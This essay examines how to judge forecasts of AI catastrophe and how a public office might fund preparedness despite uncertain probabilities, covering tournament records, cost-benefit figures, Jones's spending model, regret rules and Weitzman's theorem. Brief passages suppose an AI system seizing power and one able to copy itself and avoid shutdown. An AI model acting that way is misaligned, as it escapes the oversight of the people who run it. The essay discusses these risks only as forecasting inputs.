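Many extreme outcomes are extreme values of some quantity, such as rainfall or the number of deaths in an accident. A forecaster's probability distribution for that quantity can be well calibrated overall but wrong about the extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate test for the extremes and applies it to European rainfall. The test checks forecasts of how often the quantity passes a high threshold (occurrence) and how far beyond the threshold it then goes (severity).

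Suppose a forecaster predicts that the year's highest water level will exceed 5 metres in 1% of 1,000 towns, and 5.5 metres in half of those. If the water exceeds 5 metres in ten towns, the forecaster is right about how often floods that high occur. If it also exceeds 5.5 metres in nine of those ten, the forecaster has probably underestimated the worst floods.

An ordinary score can't replace this test. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and they show that using several rules together doesn't help.

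Researchers could apply the test to AI accidents if enough of them happen, starting with those that kill a few people. But a good result would support a forecast of extinction only if the largest disasters were bigger versions of the small ones, and an AI system that seizes power might have caused no accidents beforehand.

### How the XPT forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

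| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

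Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Any record built on rare events can mislead in this way, because a rule that always predicts no change gets excellent scores until the year a catastrophe happens.

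The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament therefore provides no evidence that more accurate forecasters are more or less worried about these risks, though thirty-eight questions are too few to exclude a modest link.

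Forecasters with good records tend to do well on similar questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, based partly on two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. There is much less evidence about longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but the samples were small and the study deliberately left out events with a very low base rate.

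The study also tested how much its results depended on luck. The specialists would have had a bigger lead if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and no lead if there had been a nuclear war.

### The record on AI progress

Like the XPT participants, forecasters in a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 expected slower progress than occurred. Sarma and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters underestimated results on benchmarks such as MATH. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

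Forecasters who expected fast progress did better in 2025. Epoch AI examined the predictions of 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high for one software benchmark and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity one. They did worse outside the benchmarks, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

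In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including himself. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

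Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up". About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with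 Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

### When the fine print decides who was right

Some forecasts about these problems will still count as correct, or remain open, after the proofs. The LEAP panel's question about them requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's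 median. A proof announced in September 2026 can't meet the 2027 deadline, so his 2% will probably score very well even though AI has solved the problem.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and the question could stay open for years.

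Alexander doesn't quote the question behind the 5%. If it was about the mathematics, 5% was far too low, but if it required the Clay Institute's acceptance before the end of 2026, 5% was too high. A reader has to check the wording of each question before using a forecaster's record, especially when the probability is small, since a condition in the rules may be the only reason it is small.

### How much a surprise should change

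Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster underestimates how fast AI will advance, so that AI events the forecaster gives a 5% chance happen 30% of the time. If not, the forecaster is well calibrated. Then one of these 5% events happens.

The event was six times as likely if the forecaster is too slow (30% rather than 5%), so the odds that the forecaster is too slow rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. Before the surprise, the reader should have treated the forecaster's next 5% as 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. After it, the reader should treat it as 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. One surprise doubles the corrected figure, but it doesn't justify ignoring the forecaster.

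If a second, unrelated 5% event also happens, the odds that the forecaster is too slow rise to 36:4, a probability of 90%. But the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results are related, because once AI had solved one such problem, it was much more likely to solve another, whether or not the forecaster was too slow. Suppose the second result had a 60% chance given a forecaster who is too slow and a 40% chance otherwise. It then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability that the forecaster is too slow from 60% to 69%.

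If the four AI results in the XPT were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities. If all four reflect the single fact that language models improved faster than expected, the figure is closer to 3 to 1.

Readers also have to count the unlikely events that didn't happen, which rarely make the news. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1:4 that the forecaster expects change too slowly, and that such a forecaster's 5% events really happen 30% of the time. If one of the twenty events happens and nineteen don't, those odds fall to about 1:220.

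Errors about AI progress have less clear implications for a forecast of extinction. The superforecasters in the XPT who answered a later survey gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, and 1% if AGI exists by 2070. If the recent surprises convinced a reader that AGI will certainly exist by 2070, the estimate based on the superforecasters' figures would rise to 1%, a little over four times as high. The surprises wouldn't justify raising it to the 6% that AI experts gave on the same condition, because the two groups' difference there is about how dangerous AGI would be, which no mathematical proof tests.

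A forecaster's judgements about when AGI will arrive and how extreme the outcome will be may share a cause. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will tend to expect both late AGI and a mild outcome, and faster progress than they expected is evidence against that assumption. If the forecaster gave an extreme outcome a 1% probability, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumption made this figure five times too low, the reader's estimate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. This is a reasonable correction. Multiplying all of the forecaster's small probabilities by ten would not be reasonable, because the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

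### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. In a direct comparison by Metaculus, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The lead had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

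The ForecastBench result has weaknesses. Superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do now. Forecasters on the market questions also see the current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its claim that professionals lead on Metaculus "by a large margin" also doesn't fit the 2026 results. Other claims that AI beats superforecasters deserve less weight because they rest on questions that already had answers, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out. Those answers may have been in a model's training data.

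Even if AI forecasters really matched humans on these questions, we would learn little about AI progress. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. Both made this mistake in giving 5% for a Millennium Prize problem. Some experts he spoke to don't think AI is a special problem for forecasters. They could be right, since forecasts about AI are so closely linked that a long run of errors may amount to only one or two independent errors. But a reader can't correct for human forecasters' underestimates of AI progress by asking an AI forecaster.

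Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that forecasting skill can only be measured by comparison, because the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions are. A tie between AI systems and people therefore doesn't show that either can forecast unprecedented events. He asked one AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and it answered 7%. Another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but AI systems learn from what people write and search the same websites, so all three could easily be wrong together.

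### Checks that don't wait for the outcome

One substitute is an early indicator, an event that will be settled soon and bears on the distant one. The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study looked for such indicators. There is a simple example in the XPT, where superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

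An indicator is most useful if forecasters write down beforehand what they will conclude from each result. The public office puts the chance of catastrophe at 3.1%. Suppose its staff think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an evaluator will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and they would raise their estimate to 8% if that happened. To be consistent, they must also plan to lower it to 1.9% if nobody finds one, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 3.1%.

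Forecasters can check the 20% against the indicator's result, but they can't check whether 8% was the right estimate to draw from it. That depends on how often such systems lead to catastrophe, and there are no cases to count.

A second substitute is the XPT's reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's answers. It can't correct an error that the group shares. Someone who predicted in December 2024 that AI researchers would answer "2054" for a Millennium Prize problem would have earned full marks, even though that answer was wrong by 28 years. The results are also easy to misread. The LEAP organisers misread those from their question about rapid progress and later revised their report, which a reader welcomed in a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

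The easiest check is whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance over a century is 63%. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. A forecaster who makes either mistake needs to change at least one number, whether or not a war occurs.

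Superforecasters in the XPT gave median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI of 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. Spread evenly over the years in each period, these imply a yearly risk about 120 times as high after 2030 as before. That could be right if they expected dangerous AI to appear only in the 2030s or later, and the two medians may come from different forecasters. But anyone who gives both probabilities should be able to say what changes around 2030, and should revise them if that change happens sooner.

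Checking whether forecasts are consistent doesn't establish whether they are accurate, and inconsistent forecasts can be accurate by luck. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who start with too high a probability for the first five years may offset that error by failing to raise it enough for the next twenty. The check also can't detect an error that affects every number alike. If the superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 were all a hundred times too low, they would be just as consistent.

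## Deciding when the date and the risk are both uncertain

The public office still has to decide whether to fund its preparedness programme. Its staff estimate a 54% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it does, so arrival in that period adds about 2.2 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe. Neither estimate is reliable, but the staff can still decide well if they know how wrong each would have to be to change the funding decision.

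### The cost of averting a death

Suppose the programme costs $1 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk from early arrival, but doesn't change the risk from later arrival. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

1. One hundredth of 2.15% is 0.0215%, or about 1 in 4,650.
2. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity kills about 800 million people, so the programme averts 0.0215% × 800 million = 172,000 expected deaths.
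3. Dividing $1 billion by 172,000 gives about $5,800 for each death averted.

Governments routinely put a money value on a life when they set safety rules, and American agencies use about $10 million. If the office uses a much more cautious $1 million, the programme breaks even when it averts 1,000 expected deaths. That requires a risk reduction of 1.25 in a million, and the staff estimate a reduction 172 times as large.

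The programme still has a 99.98% chance of making no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. A cost below $1 million a life also doesn't make it the best use of the money, since the best malaria charities save a life for about $5,000.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the staff's figures.

| Input | Staff's figure | Range | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
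| Arrival within ten years | 54% | 20% to 80% | $15,600 to $3,900 |
| Catastrophe if arrival is early | 4% | 0.4% to 10% | $58,000 to $2,300 |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | 800 million | 800 million to 8 billion | $5,800 to $580 |
| Share of the risk removed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | $5.8 million to $580 |

The date matters least to this decision, although people argue about it most. Only the share of the risk that the programme removes can reverse the decision by itself, and the staff have the least evidence about that share. Several moderately pessimistic inputs can also reverse it together. For example, with a 20% chance of early arrival, a 0.4% chance of catastrophe and a programme that removes one thousandth of the risk, each death averted costs about $1.6 million.

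### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks the same question about a whole economy. He treats extinction from AI as a one-off risk that people can reduce by giving up some consumption. They should keep spending until another dollar would be worth as much to them as consumption. He writes this condition as

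*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *δ* is the risk itself. *V* is the value of the rest of an average person's life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a *V* of about 180. With *η* at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which suggests spending nearly 2% of GDP.

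In the full model, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. All of these calculations exclude future generations.

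Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones thinks spending on AI risk should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. That lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which works out to about $40 million per life saved, four times Jones's value. The model compares one year's cost with a benefit that takes ten years of spending to produce, and this appears to cause the discrepancy. If we count all ten years of cost and keep his other baseline assumptions, the first dollar produces only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount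 to spend is zero.

But Jones counts only the lives of the people who pay, and preventing extinction would also save the other 96% of humanity. If Americans valued everyone's lives as highly as their own, the first dollar would buy about $10 of benefit.

Jones is also far more pessimistic than the office about how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million, while the office expects a reduction of 1 in 4,650, about 1,900 times as large. With Jones's figure, the office's programme would avert about 90 expected deaths at $11 million each. He may be too pessimistic about small budgets, since his curve makes the first billion only slightly more productive than each of the next thousand, and a new field usually has some cheap opportunities. But his figures and the office's are both guesses, so evidence about what such programmes achieve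 would help both more than a better forecast of the date.

### Planning across arrival dates

Some projects are useful only once they are finished, and transformative AI may arrive first. The office estimates a 38% chance that it will arrive within five years, so a project that becomes useful only after five years keeps 62% of its expected value. That project is still better than one that works immediately if, without that risk, it would be more than 1.6 times as valuable.

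Toby Ord applies this reasoning to books in his Forethought essay. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publication and time for readers to respond. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He applies the same logic to training students, starting a research field and founding an organisation. Giving What We Can, for example, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, has attracted more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

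A project that takes ten years still has a 46% chance of being ready in time, even though the office's median date is in the ninth year. People often make the mistake of treating the median as a deadline, which would rule out such a project.

For work that reduces catastrophic risk, the discount should be somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The office thinks early arrivals are twice as dangerous as late ones, and a slow project finishes too late to help with the earliest. Half of the office's 3.1% total risk comes from arrivals in the first five years, so a five-year project keeps only about 50% of its value and needs to be twice as good as an immediate one to match it.

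Ord recommends a portfolio of projects suited to different arrival dates. He wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, the core technology may have changed and voters may feel very differently about AI. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies could be useless by then.

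Some researchers who accept a wide range of dates still think most people should concentrate on early arrival. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are working on it, and that planning is easier for a world that resembles the present. They also expect preparation for early arrival to help more with late arrival than the reverse. For example, a method of monitoring today's AI systems might remain useful for decades, but a university department founded for the 2040s would be little help in 2028.

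Suppose a quick project keeps 70% of its effectiveness if AI arrives late, while a slow project keeps only 20% if AI arrives early. With 2.15 points of early risk and 0.92 of late risk, the slow project has to be about twice as effective to be equally good. This is a strong reason to favour quick work, but a slow project can be that much more effective, especially once other people have taken the best quick ones.

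### Why uncertainty is a poor reason to wait

Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Ord expects some government ministers to do the same with forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, choosing whichever credible date suits them.

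He also rejects waiting until the uncertainty goes away, because it will probably last until transformative AI is about to arrive, leaving governments time for only crude responses. The office's figures support him. If it waits a year, there is an 11% chance that transformative AI arrives in that time. If it doesn't arrive, the chance for the following year falls only to 10%, so the office will have lost a year and learned very little about the date.

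Waiting can make sense when a good signal will arrive in time. Sarma and colleagues suggest different signals for different policies. They think security measures should take effect when AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are observed, but governments need years to build the systems that deliver it, so they have to start building them before the losses appear. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast date.

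They also recommend deciding in advance which observations would prompt a review, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks. But they advise against making the response automatic. AI has passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The office could follow this advice by approving its $1 billion in stages and reviewing the programme whenever it makes one of these observations.

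Preparing early has drawbacks too. An office that always favors caution could justify almost any budget. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on calculations like the office's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes the people who lose by it an explanation, and citing an expert's unexplained probability doesn't give them one.

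They don't think anyone can give a better explanation. Past cases, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the AI experts' 75th percentile for extinction by 2100 was 12%, at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th percentile.

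They also argue that a good track record can't show whose small probabilities to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score. But this assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 1,100 questions about events with a true chance below 1% would be enough with the logarithmic score. Nobody has 1,100 separate, settled questions about AI disasters, so the practical problem remains.

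Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it. They accept that forecasts could also be too low, but put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom.

The usual answer is that the office's decision implies an estimate even if the office refuses to give one. Suppose it values a life at $1 million and has no better use for the money. If it rejects the programme, it is acting as if the programme would reduce the risk by less than 1.25 in a million, and if it funds the programme, by more than that.

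Scott Alexander defends such numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, he argues, someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to put the chance at 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he takes this to show that they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

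The 50% is doubtful because it depends on dividing the future into two possibilities. Someone who listed "AI destroys the world", "AI transforms it" and "nothing much happens" would put the chance of destruction at a third. But Alexander is right that people who call a risk negligible have made an estimate. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a related point. If forecasts are as unreliable as the two argue, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

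Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast may be low only because it assumes people will act. If people would probably deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, forecasters should give a low probability of impact, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasters can deal with this by estimating the risk if nobody acts. With AI, it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The office therefore has to state which precautions its 4% already assumes, or it may credit its programme with work that others would have done anyway.

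These answers show that the office can't avoid judging the risk, but not that its judgement is good enough to justify coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a ban that rests mainly on somebody's 10% estimate, but weaker against a preparedness programme, which restricts nobody and costs each taxpayer little. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

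### Ranges instead of single probabilities

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- The evidence guarantees a star on one side in six. He calls this 17% the *belief* in a star.
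- The evidence rules out a star on two sides, which leaves four in six. He calls this 67% the *plausibility*.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability is 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from ignorance about the other three sides, which you can't see from the 33% alone. The same can happen with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group at first gave a probability of catastrophe 250 times as high as the sceptics'. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have had equal belief in a catastrophe, if the sceptics thought they had much more evidence against one.

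The method has a serious weakness when analysts combine opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, and as low as 3% if they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining beliefs can give strange and varied results. Asking his two extra questions is useful and takes little effort, but analysts need to be careful when they combine the answers.

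A simpler approach is to keep a range of ordinary probabilities and check the decision at both ends, much as Karger advises doing with different groups' forecasts. The programme passes its $1 million test if the chance of catastrophe after early arrival is anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, so the staff don't need to agree on that number. But if they think the programme could remove anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 of the risk, it fails at the low end and passes easily at the high end, and they need another rule to decide.

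### Rules for decisions without trusted probabilities

Robust decision-making means looking for an option that does acceptably well under many assumptions, and identifying the conditions under which it fails. The office could combine three probabilities of early arrival (20%, 54% and 80%) with three probabilities of catastrophe (0.4%, 4% and 10%) and three values for the share of risk removed (1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100). The programme passes in 17 of the 27 combinations. It fails in all nine combinations with the lowest share removed, and in one other.

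The 17 isn't a probability, because the staff chose the combinations and have no reason to think them equally likely. The pattern of failures is more useful because it shows that the office should test whether the programme works before spending most of the money. The office could also redesign the programme to help with pandemics or cyberattacks. If that saved 1,000 lives, the programme would pay for itself at $1 million a life even if AI posed no risk. Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, which they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

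Another rule is to minimise regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available. Suppose the office could also fund a $50 billion programme that removes two hundredths of the early-arrival risk. The table shows net benefits when each life is valued at $1 million.

| Choice | Early arrival, and the programmes work | Any other future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
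| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | $590 billion |
| $1 billion programme | $319 billion | −$1 billion | $271 billion |
| $50 billion programme | $590 billion | −$50 billion | $50 billion |

The rule selects the $50 billion programme because its worst-case regret is the lowest. It doesn't require a probability for either future, which is attractive when nobody trusts the estimates. But it would select the same programme even if the first future were almost impossible. By expected value, the larger programme is better only if that future has more than about a 15% chance. An office that is confident the chance is below 15% should choose by expected value instead.

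Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports Ord's case against waiting, but the office still has to work out whether its programme is cost-effective.

Under the strict version of the principle, people should avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. Applied literally, this oddly favours not funding the programme. A catastrophe can happen whether or not the office funds it, but if the programme also fails, the money is gone as well, so doing nothing has a slightly better worst case. The strict version also rules out both allowing and banning advanced AI if the technology might prevent a deadly pandemic, because either choice could then end in catastrophe.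 Many people would expect it to require a ban.

Each rule leaves out some information about how likely the futures are, so none can fully replace probability. Checking the decision across a range of assumptions is the most useful rule here because it shows the staff what they need to find out.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued, in work on climate change, that cost-benefit analysis can break down when extreme outcomes are possible. His result is known as the dismal theorem.

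One is that the probability of disaster has a fat tail, which means it falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman showed that a fat tail can result from having little data. People who don't know how variable the climate is have to allow for it being far more variable than their records suggest.

The other is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. In a formula common in economics, which Jones also uses, someone who consumes a tenth as much gets a hundred times the benefit from an extra dollar.

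Suppose average consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The last column grows tenfold in each row, so the total is infinite. People should then be willing to give up almost everything today to be sure of having one more dollar in the worst futures. If each tenfold fall were instead a thousand times less likely than the one before, the column would read 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be about 0.11. The result therefore depends on the probabilities of disasters far outside anyone's experience.

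William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the total is finite and ordinary analysis works. He also thought the second condition had unbelievable consequences. Anyone who accepted it would pay almost any price to remove a vanishingly small chance of losing everything, but societies spend little on the small risks from asteroids.

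Jones's version of the formula also counts death as a finite loss but a life with almost no consumption as infinitely bad. This makes extreme poverty infinitely worse than extinction, which is a good reason not to trust the formula when consumption is near zero.

Weitzman knew that the infinity came from the formula, and he limited the loss by putting a finite value on survival. He still worried that the answer would depend heavily on the limit an analyst chose. For the office, the limit is clearer than in his climate example, because a catastrophe can't kill more than the eight billion people alive. If the office values each life at $1 million, extinction costs $8 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of it has an expected cost of $8 billion.

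A fat tail still matters below that limit. The office assumed that a catastrophe kills exactly 800 million people. Suppose instead that 800 million is the minimum, and that the chance of at least a given number of deaths halves each time that number doubles, up to eight billion. The average catastrophe then kills about 2.6 billion people, and the programme averts about 568,000 expected deaths at $1,760 each. Allowing for the tail makes the programme about three times as valuable, but uncertainty about how well it works could change its value by a factor of a thousand or more.

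## Deciding about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

The public office's limit of eight billion deaths doesn't apply to someone who also counts future generations. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives. A person who acted on this would let 100,000 people die for a reduction in risk that would almost certainly make no difference.

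Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize can justify giving up a guaranteed good, however small the chance of winning the prize. Most people find this view absurd, but the alternatives are strange too.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might gain an infinite reward in heaven. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes his reasoning: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Any nonzero chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so it makes no difference how unlikely God's existence is. One difficulty is that a different god might give an infinite reward for disbelief, so disbelief has infinite expected value too.

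In Nicolaus Bernoulli's St Petersburg game, every prize is finite but the expected winnings are infinite. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many possible results. Yet the player has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000.

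The puzzle is easy to resolve when the prizes are money. If the casino can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, about $1.07 billion, the game is worth only $31. An extra dollar also matters less to a rich winner than to a poor one. But the puzzle remains if the prizes are lives saved, each life counts as much as the last, and there is no limit on how many can be saved.

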